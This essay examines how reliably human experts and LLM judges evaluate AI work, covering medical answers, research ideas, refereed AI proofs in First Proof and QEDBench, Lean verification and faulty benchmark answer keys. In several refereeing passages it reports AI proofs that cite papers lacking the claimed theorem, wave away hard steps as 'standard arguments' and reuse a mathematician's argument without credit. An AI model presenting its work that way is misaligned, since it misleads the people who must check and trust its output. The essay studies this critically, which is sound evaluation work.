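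The same three experts later labelled answers to 22 of the questions without knowing whether the AI had used Redpine's product. They could mark each required claim as stated, contradicted or not addressed by the answer, or say that they could not assess it. The average kappa between two experts was 0.48, compared with 0.36 in HealthBench and 0.61 for the physicians who marked the German flashcard answers.

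Before anyone labelled an answer, Dorm and Vesterbacka set minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can handle several raters and missing labels. They required 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so the researchers declined to call their LLM judge adequate. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had a kappa of 0.59 with the average expert, higher than the experts had with one another. The researchers describe this as alignment with a noisy panel and do not claim that the model is better than the experts.

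Redpine benefits if its product beats web search, but it gains little from reporting that its experts disagreed. So the agreement figures are the more credible part of the study, though they come from 154 claims and three people.

Agreement among the three experts varied sharply by subject, with an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis, 0.52 on cardiology, 0.23 on neuroimmunology and 0.20 on immunology. All three labelled the same questions, so each was probably working outside their own field on some of them. Unfamiliarity with the subject might explain the low agreement, but vaguer claims might also explain it. The immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

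### Which research ideas will work

Readers can check a report against its sources, but researchers regularly judge ideas for experiments that have no results yet, such as when they review grant proposals or choose a project.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, to write one project proposal each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and expert judges in a small test could not tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones. Blind to the source, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews on topics they had chosen, scoring novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10.

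To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| What experts reviewed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Research ideas | 56.1% |
| Finished papers, NeurIPS 2021 | 66.0% |
| Finished papers on language models, ICLR 2024 | 71.9% |

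NeurIPS and ICLR are leading conferences in machine learning. The 56.1% is low even for a subjective task, because the measure leaves out the middle half of the ideas, where disagreement is likely to be greatest. The best LLM judge did worse, at 53.3%.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10). On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

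### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. New expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, then scored the finished projects.

| Average score (1–10) | 19 human ideas, before | After | 24 AI ideas, before | After |
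|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas led on every score. Afterwards they trailed on every score, though these final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once. The drop was significantly larger for AI ideas than for human ones, so the first reviewers had systematically overrated the AI ideas. The AI proposals were about a third longer than the human ones even after the restyling, which may have helped them. Scores before and after the experiments mostly correlated weakly, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was negative.

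Researchers who carried out the ideas sometimes had to change the experiments. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but such changes explain only a small part of the drop in scores, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The second set of scores is also a matter of opinion, although these reviewers could see the experimental results.

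The reversal is a reason to be cautious about *AInstein*, in which Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) showed 20 AI researchers pairs of solutions to the same research problem without saying who wrote them. When judging whether a solution would solve the problem, the researchers preferred a language model's solution to the published one in 73.5% of decided comparisons. They also agreed with one another least on that question (kappa = 0.16). Nobody implemented the models' solutions.

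### Predicting which method wins

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) compared researchers' predictions with benchmark results rather than opinions. The study took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, described each without its results, and counted the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner. Twenty-five NLP researchers predicted the winners of 45 pairs. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair, and 68% of the 25 had published on their assigned topic.

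| Who predicted | Correct, of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs, with a paper search | 64.4% |

The majority vote did no better than chance. The 60.0% that Wen and colleagues call a ceiling for human performance is the score of the best expert on each topic, whom they chose using the same pairs used to calculate that score. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average about 69%, so the 60.0% is no evidence that even the best experts had any skill at the task.

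Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, similar to agreement among conference reviewers. That is only slightly above chance. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would each match the majority 69% of the time. The agreement is therefore little evidence that the experts shared a mistaken view, although on pairs where the more mathematically complex method lost, the complexity often misled them.

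The trained model beat the experts by seven pairs out of 45, which is suggestive at best. Its 77% score on the full set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence that the task is somewhat predictable. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% without that training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work, building 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train small models. Its premise is that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about such contests, but the 25 experts' results give that little support.

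*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), a newer study, points the other way. It gave people and GPT-4o the same packets of evidence and asked them about 100 advances in AI. People were right on 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. Many of the advances had already happened, and although participants were told to skip any they recognised, some may have half remembered the news. The questions also came with selected evidence, whereas Wen's experts had only two descriptions and their own knowledge.

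### Why knowing the field helps less

Expertise helps reviewers check whether a research idea is new. In 80 of the 298 reviews for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new, which an outsider would have struggled to do. Checking whether an idea will work requires doing the experiment.

Researchers also get poor training in that judgment, by Kahneman and Klein's standard of quick, unequivocal feedback. They wait months to learn how the projects they pursue turn out, and they seldom find out about the ones they turn down. When a project fails, the cause may be the idea, a bug or an unsuitable dataset. Failed methods also appear in print less often than successful ones, so reading widely gives a skewed sense of what works. By contrast, someone who checks citations learns within minutes whether the source contains the claim.

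These studies had no non-expert group, so they can't show how much worse an outsider would do. On Wen's pairs, the experts' advantage over outsiders must have been small, unless outsiders would have scored below chance.

Scientists may still know which results they can predict. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI and several universities wrote 405 questions about the results of experiments in recent physics, chemistry and biology papers. Experts answered about 20% of them correctly, and the 15 models tested answered 14% to 26% correctly. The experts and models also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. Since they averaged 20%, at most about a fifth of their predictions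 can have been in the most predictable group. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated a result.

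## Mathematicians refereeing AI proofs: First Proof

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, mathematicians should be good judges of proofs, because all the evidence is on the page. Each step either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't, and two readers who disagree can recheck the disputed step until one concedes. Researchers struggle to predict which experiment will work because the evidence does not exist yet.

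A research proof relies on ideas that few people outside one subfield know, so few readers are qualified to check it. A wrong proof can also take longer to check than a right one, because a reader who finds a gap still has to work out whether some known argument would fill it.

### The first batch: ten questions and no graders

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions whose answers they had found in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system. The mathematicians kept their own proofs, each about five pages or shorter, encrypted until February 13.

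First Proof has no grading scheme. Answers in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark are numbers or formulas that a program can compare with a key, but a problem may have several valid proofs, so a human expert has to read each submitted proof.

OpenAI submitted proofs from a model it was still training. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company, relying on expert feedback, first thought at least five were probably correct, and later six. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. The organisers had also tried public models, which confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review.

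According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check. They also couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done without a mathematician's help.

### Blind refereeing in the second batch

For the next round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the tests themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check the results. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and one each from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had one attempt at each of ten unpublished problems, with no human help. There were 39 submissions because a technical fault kept ProofCouncil from returning anything for one problem.

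The people who wrote the problems suggested referees in the same area, and three agreed to serve for each problem. The editors replaced the AI systems' names with animal names and gave each proof to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They gave each proof one of four grades, with the most weight on correctness. The editors then settled on a single verdict for each one.

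| Grade | Meaning | Editors' verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass. A referee unsure whether a gap was minor or major had to consider whether a knowledgeable mathematician could repair it so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness on five each, and the Princeton harness on one.

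An answer key would have been a poor guide for grading some of these proofs. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. Nobody knows the full answer. The mathematicians who posed it had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking it to a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it proved the inequality for every p of the form 1/k and for most of the form 2/k, and showed that it fails for almost every p above 1/3. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions. On problem 5, ProofCouncil's proof differed from the human one and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

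### What the referees disagreed about

The editors published a summary of the referees' views on each of the 39 proofs. For 22 of them, the summaries report the same grade from every referee who recorded one. They describe a split on only two proofs, both by ProofCouncil, and neither split was over whether the proof should pass. On problem 1, one referee rated the proof essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. On problem 8, the referees debated whether the proof needed major revisions or should be rejected.

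The summaries don't make clear how the other 15 proofs were individually graded. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) helps to clarify this because it draws on the referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system, presumably Princeton's, whose proofs each contained many errors, which left 29 proofs. They then kept only the proofs that every referee had rated flawless or every referee had found seriously flawed. Sixteen remained, 3 correct and 13 flawed.

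The editors failed 13 of these 29 proofs, the same number that Barkallah and colleagues kept as flawed, so it appears that every referee agreed whenever the editors failed a proof. The referees agreed less often that a proof was perfect. The editors called five proofs essentially flawless, but only three of those got that grade from every referee.

The 13 proofs that Barkallah and colleagues left out include some for which every referee asked for minor revisions. According to the editors' summaries, there were six of these, so the referees disagreed on at most seven of the 29 proofs. The summaries describe the mathematics in all seven as correct or easy to fix. By comparison, HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a criterion.

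The mathematicians may have agreed partly because they met in the same place and could ask one another clarifying questions about the mathematics. The editors had, however, told them to make their own judgments.

Most complaints about passing proofs concerned credit and presentation. Missing or wrong citations were a main complaint about eight of the 12 proofs that needed minor revisions, and referees objected mainly to the wording, notation or length of the other four. For problem 2, three systems adapted the proof in a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's proof line by line, kept his labels, and never cited him. A journal would probably have rejected a human's submission for this, but the proof was correct, so it passed. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA proof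 cited older papers but not his.

### Where the proofs failed

AI proofs tended to treat the routine parts in meticulous detail and skip the hardest step. Abouzaid and colleagues report that some proofs claimed the step followed from "standard arguments", while others cited papers that did not contain the result. Three cases show how much a referee had to know to catch this:

- **Problem 4.** ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed.
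- **Problem 5.** ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a published result. The result holds "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions on a negligible set, and the proof used it as if it held everywhere. This was the step that ChatGPT's own text had called the key point. The editors thought that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.
- **Problem 8.** ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as a known fact. One of its two citations covered only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought that the claim was probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. They spent a lot of time looking for a way.

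A patient mathematician from another field might have caught the first error by opening Guth's paper. Catching the second requires comparing the published theorem with the version in the proof and seeing that the difference decides the problem. Catching the third requires knowing the literature well enough to say that a fact isn't in it. The third case also shows why a wrong proof can take so long to read, since the referees kept working on the claim after they found the gap.

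Correct proofs were sometimes slow to check too. One referee found the UCLA proof for problem 6 essentially flawless but so full of interleaved and unmotivated arguments that it was quite difficult to check line by line.

### Can a model do the refereeing?

Barkallah and colleagues built their set of 16 proofs to test an automatic referee. The referee is a language model that rewrites a proof as a series of small blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it depends on are sound. They compared this method with having the model read the whole proof at once, using GPT-5.5 for both.

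The referees had found 24 distinct errors. One run of the block method found 66% of them, compared with 54% for reading the whole proof, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched an error the referees had reported.

The remaining quarter of the objections count as false alarms, which assumes that the referees listed every error. A referee who has found a fatal gap may not look hard for smaller ones, so some of these objections could be right. The test also leaves out the proofs on which referees differed, which are probably harder to judge. It includes only three correct proofs, too few to show much about how often the method would reject a sound one. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it.

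Verdicts from an automatic referee can look much better than those from human referees. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer UCLA system on the second batch and recorded passes on all ten problems. For nine of these, a model checking the system's work accepted a full proof. The human referees had passed the earlier UCLA harness on five problems. The new system may well be better, but its ten passes include problem 4, on which none of the four original systems made substantial progress. The researchers say these verdicts differ from expert validation.

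### The third batch: a penalty for wrong proofs

Thirty referees met again in October 2026, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so a correct proof with poor citations no longer received the same mark as a proof with a small mathematical error.

Jiang and colleagues report that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a proof needed an average correctness score of at least 0.5 from its two or three referees to pass. A proof can therefore fail because of one score of −1, even if two other referees give it 1, since the average is then 0.33.

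In a press release on October 14, First Proof (2026) says that the negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Suppose that a right proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system that has a probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

points for submitting, so it should submit only proofs that are more likely right than wrong.

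| | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|
| Systems tested | 4 | 5 |
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Proofs to referee | 39 | 45 |
| Referees | 30 | 30 |
| Marks per referee and proof | One grade | Three scores |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 |
| Problems solved by ProofCouncil | 6 | 9 |

First Proof describes ProofCouncil's 9 as two more than in the second batch, which implies it solved 7 then. The earlier report records six passes and the technical fault on problem 6, a problem its authors thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved. OpenAI's model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the second batch and GPT-6 Astra in the third.

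The penalty saved the referees some work because Siege, a harness from Anthropic, held back its answers to five of the ten problems. But the other four systems submitted all of their answers, including Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3. All of Humanize's proofs contained major errors. Penalties reduce the referees' reading only if a system can identify its bad proofs and is designed to withhold them.

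Each referee probably had slightly more to read than in June because there was one more system. With two or three referees per proof, the average referee had between 2.6 and 3.9 proofs in the second batch and between 3 and 4.5 in the third. The proofs may also have been longer, and each now needed three scores. First Proof's press release does not give the referees' hours.

The separate scores confirmed that correctness was improving faster than scholarship. Only four of Astra's ten proofs had adequate citations, and seven of ProofCouncil's did. ProofCouncil was the most successful system, but a third of its proofs received a negative average score for exposition.

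### University-level proofs: QEDBench

First Proof has too few proofs to measure error rates precisely. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 AI proofs by giving five models 272 problems at the late undergraduate or early graduate level. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs in areas where they had published. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

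The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. They passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. The table shows the results for three of them, treating the experts' verdicts as correct. Gonzalez and colleagues report all the pass rates and false acceptances, but only DeepSeek-V3's false rejections. The other two false rejection figures follow from the pass rates.

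| LLM judge | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but GPT-5.2 Pro was the better judge because it accepted fewer wrong proofs and rejected fewer right ones. DeepSeek-V3 accepted many wrong proofs, but the right ones it rejected partly offset them in its pass rate. Even GPT-5.2 Pro accepted more than a third of the proofs that the experts had failed.

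The models' leniency depended on the subject. In combinatorics, which often requires the solver to construct a new object, Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts, scoring 0.14 and 0.15 below them. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted the omission of steps that specialists routinely skip when evaluating a standard integral, while the models marked the proof down for it.

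The experts forgave some omissions, but they often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof used an advanced theorem to avoid the central derivation, or assumed without justification that an object was finite. The First Proof referees similarly tolerated untidy routine steps but rejected proofs that left out the hard step. In both projects, the experts' advantage seems to be that they know which missing steps matter.

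More detailed instructions did not give GPT-5.2 Pro this ability. When it used a stricter rubric that penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.69 under the general rubric. Two weaker judges, Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

QEDBench treats the experts' final scores as correct, but Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that those scores may undervalue unusual but valid proofs. The judges were older models, and newer ones may do better.

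### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the expert

A mathematician can avoid most of this reading if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. If the kernel accepts the proof, nobody needs to read the steps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the mathematician meant.

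An error in that translation can be hard to spot. Suppose a theorem says every number with a certain property is even, and the code defines the property so strictly that no number has it. The kernel will accept a proof, because there are no numbers to check. It would also accept a proof that all such numbers are odd. Jiang and colleagues list more ordinary faults that their system looks for, including extra assumptions, missing cases and weaker conclusions.

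The faults that referees found in the second batch show how the work would be divided.

| Fault in a second-batch proof | Would Lean's check expose it? |
|---|---|
| Quoted a theorem that the cited paper does not contain (problem 4, ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the code simply assumed the theorem |
| Used an "almost everywhere" result as if it held everywhere (problem 5, ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the code assumed the stronger version |
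| Proved a weaker theorem than the one posed (problem 4, UCLA) | No |
| Invented a wrong definition of the central concept (problem 10, Princeton) | No |
| Reused another mathematician's argument without credit (problem 2, ProofCouncil) | No |

Lean's kernel would have caught the errors that took the most careful reading. Catching the weaker theorem and the wrong definition requires a person who knows what the concept means, but that person can read a much shorter text. Software can list every unproved assumption in a Lean proof, so a person can check that nothing important was assumed. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that Lean does not check whether a proof is new. That still takes someone who knows the literature, as it did for Schwartz's problem.

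Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, make the same distinction. The kernel verifies one exact formal statement, given the axioms and libraries it uses. How much an expert must read therefore depends on those libraries. If a shared library already defines all the concepts, the theorem may take only a few lines. If a concept is new, like the central object of problem 7, which the problem's authors had invented, the expert must also check every new definition. Barkallah and colleagues note that existing libraries are far from covering modern research, and that translating a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

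AI systems have since produced formal proofs too long for anyone to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow that has about 230,000 lines of Lean code. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. If the code compiles, experts can focus on checking the formal statement, its definitions and its axioms.

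Even this smaller task may not get done right away when results arrive in bulk. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

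All three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without complete Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). This would be expected if Lean prevents errors, but three cases are weak evidence. Roughly 216 of the 372 results (58%) have no complete Lean proof, so even if withdrawals had nothing to do with Lean, all three would come from that group about one time in five. Someone has to check the results in that group by reading the proofs.

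## Correct AI answers that experts marked wrong or did not expect

The mathematicians who refereed AI proofs worried mainly about accepting a wrong one. Rejecting a correct answer is harder to notice, because people seldom recheck answers they have marked wrong.

The largest known cases come from faulty answer keys, because a program that grades against one repeats the expert's mistake for every model tested.

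### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a good test of expert answer keys because its makers prepared them so carefully. According to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024), more than 60 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems, most of which take a specialist hours or days. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one.

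Epoch AI's estimate of how many problems contained errors then rose in two steps.

| Date | Who checked | Problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second human reviewers, on a random subsample | About 5% |
| May 2026 | An AI-assisted review, before humans had confirmed its findings | About a third |
| June 2026 | The same review, after human checking | 42% |

The middle figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, which described the errors as fatal and most of the flags as probably valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and removed 5, and corrected 12 in the hardest set (Tier 4) and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

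Chance in choosing the 2024 subsample can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors and the second reviewers had caught them all, they would have found about 21 even in a sample of 50. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that the second reviewers found about one error in eight. The comparison is rough because Epoch added problems after 2024 and the two reviews may have counted errors differently.

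Not every error would have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", but the changelog gives only totals. The share of problems on which a correct answer would have been marked wrong could be closer to a third than to 42%.

### What was wrong with the problems

In January 2026, before the big review, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In one, a fault in the answer-checking program meant that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 received no credit for correct answers.

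The other problem was misstated, so Epoch could not regrade the old answers. It gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Tier 4 then had 48 private problems, so each was worth about two percentage points.

Epoch also found an error in the wording of a public sample problem. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as printed, but the key gave the answer to the problem the author had meant to write.

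abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, lists lost minus signs, counts that were off by one, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking code as apparent causes of the wider errors. The post also says that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped to find many of them. It is a commentary without sources, so the list is at best a plausible guide, though the faulty checking program from January fits it.

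### Why expert review missed the errors

This kind of slip is hard to spot. If the answer to a problem is a twelve-digit number, nobody can tell by looking that it should be one larger. A reviewer who reads the author's solution can judge whether the method is sound, but finding a dropped sign may mean redoing the calculation, which can take days. The reviewer also knows what the author meant, and so may not notice that the problem as written means something else.

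Few people could have caught these errors quickly. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems in 2024 and told Epoch that they were "all not really in my area" and that he had no idea how to solve them.

Weak models' results also gave no one a reason to recheck the answer keys. Suppose that 100 of 300 problems have a wrong key, that a model is equally likely to solve problems with right and wrong keys, and that its wrong answers never match a wrong key. The program then marks the model wrong whenever it correctly answers one of those 100 problems.

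| Model truly solves | Answers that differ from the key | Of these, answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 296 | 2 (1%) |
| 50% | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| 88% | 124 | 88 (71%) |

In 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, so when a model's answer differed from the answer key, it would almost always have been right to blame the model. By 2026, with the same problems and answer keys, blaming the model would have been wrong more often than not.

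A strong model's disagreement still doesn't prove the answer key wrong, particularly if the problem is flawed. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark by 64 mathematicians that includes 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. A model gets credit for those only if it names the flaw. The best model did so on just under half, and Qwen3 models on less than 3%. Most of the time, the models confidently gave an answer instead.

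### How far the scores moved

According to Epoch AI, models rank in a similar order on the corrected problems but all score higher. The published records make it hard to isolate the effect of the corrections, because the models also improved over the same months. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the old problems. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4.

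Errors in the answer keys could account for anywhere from none to all of the gap between 50% and 87%. Epoch left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged. A model that solved 87% of those and lost every point on the other 128 would have scored 50% on the old version, which matches GPT-5.4 Pro's record. If errors made it lose only a third of the 300 problems and it solved 87% of the rest, it would have scored 58%. Measuring the effect would require running the same model on both versions.

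Earlier conclusions about what models could not do need the same caution. Epoch AI's *AI in math* still lists Epoch's October 2025 estimates that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time and that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. If about a third of the answer keys were unusable, even a perfect model could not have scored much above 67%, so the mathematicians' own errors may explain part of the estimated limit.

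Using AI in an audit tends to bias the corrections toward higher scores, because people are more likely to inspect a problem when strong models' answers differ from the answer key than when a model and the key share a mistake. Epoch's reviewers checked the AI's flags themselves, which helps keep a model's faulty argument from persuading them to change a correct key but does less to catch errors that the AI never flagged. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and stands to gain from higher scores, but the similar rankings suggest that the corrections didn't favour its models in particular.

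### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 difficult questions written by academics in many fields. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI agents for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that 29 ± 3.7% of their official answers conflicted with published evidence.

One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists had made an atom or two of it by then, and each lasted less than a thousandth of a second. Theory suggests that in bulk it would be neither a gas nor chemically inert. A chemist might well answer radon, which the grading program would mark wrong.

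An answer that conflicts with published evidence is not necessarily wrong, since papers also contradict one another. "Humanity's Last Exam" had estimated that experts would disagree with about 15% of its public answers. After FutureHouse's criticism, the exam team had specialists review the biology, chemistry and health questions again, estimated disagreement on those at about 18%, and promised to keep revising the set. An answer that one specialist rejects and another defends might count towards the 29% that FutureHouse found in conflict with published evidence, but not towards the 18%.

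The collection method made wrong answer keys more common. Question writers first tested each question on several leading models, and the organisers generally kept it only if the models failed. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, because a model that knows the right answer will not match a wrong key. The error rate rises from 5% to 21% before any review. Reviewers could have removed some of these questions, but their instructions did not require them to check a full solution if that would take more than about five minutes.

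GPQA checked its questions more carefully by having a second specialist attempt each one, but at least one of its sample questions still seems to have an incorrect answer key.

A later revision of Humanity's Last Exam corrected many questions and set aside 689 more as uncertain, with notes on the expertise needed to settle them. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. A model's confidence was also strongly associated with errors in the question or answer key. A developer could use confidence to decide which questions a specialist should recheck first, though results on SOOHAK show that models can also be confident about nonsense.

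### Marking against one solution

Even a correct answer key can mislead an evaluator who treats its method as the only valid one. A student who uses conservation of energy where the key uses forces may get the same result in half the lines, but an evaluator who looks for each step in the key will find most of them missing.

In a physics-marking study from March 2026, the LLM judges made errors of this sort, but the human marker did not. Because the study had only one human marker, it provides little evidence of how often experts make the same errors.

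Mathematicians have mostly accepted AI solutions that took a different route than expected. First Proof's referees passed proofs that differed from the human ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the combinatorialist Jay Pantone judged two solutions to his problems valid, although the models had taken numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

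These authors had an easier task than a normal evaluator because they read the solutions after the program had confirmed that the answers matched their own. Nobody knows how Pantone would have judged the same shortcuts if he had not known the answer.

Because only the final answer was marked, the models could not lose credit for their methods, but they could lose it for any mistake in the key. An expert who reads the reasoning might object to the method but is more likely to notice a mistake in the key. Someone who had read the models' work on the misprinted public problem would probably have seen that they had solved the problem as printed.

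### What specialists did not expect

In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. The move surprised the professionals commenting on the match, and some wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and strong players now regard the move as a good one. The commentators first judged it by their long experience of how good human players play, and they changed their judgment within hours because of how the game went.

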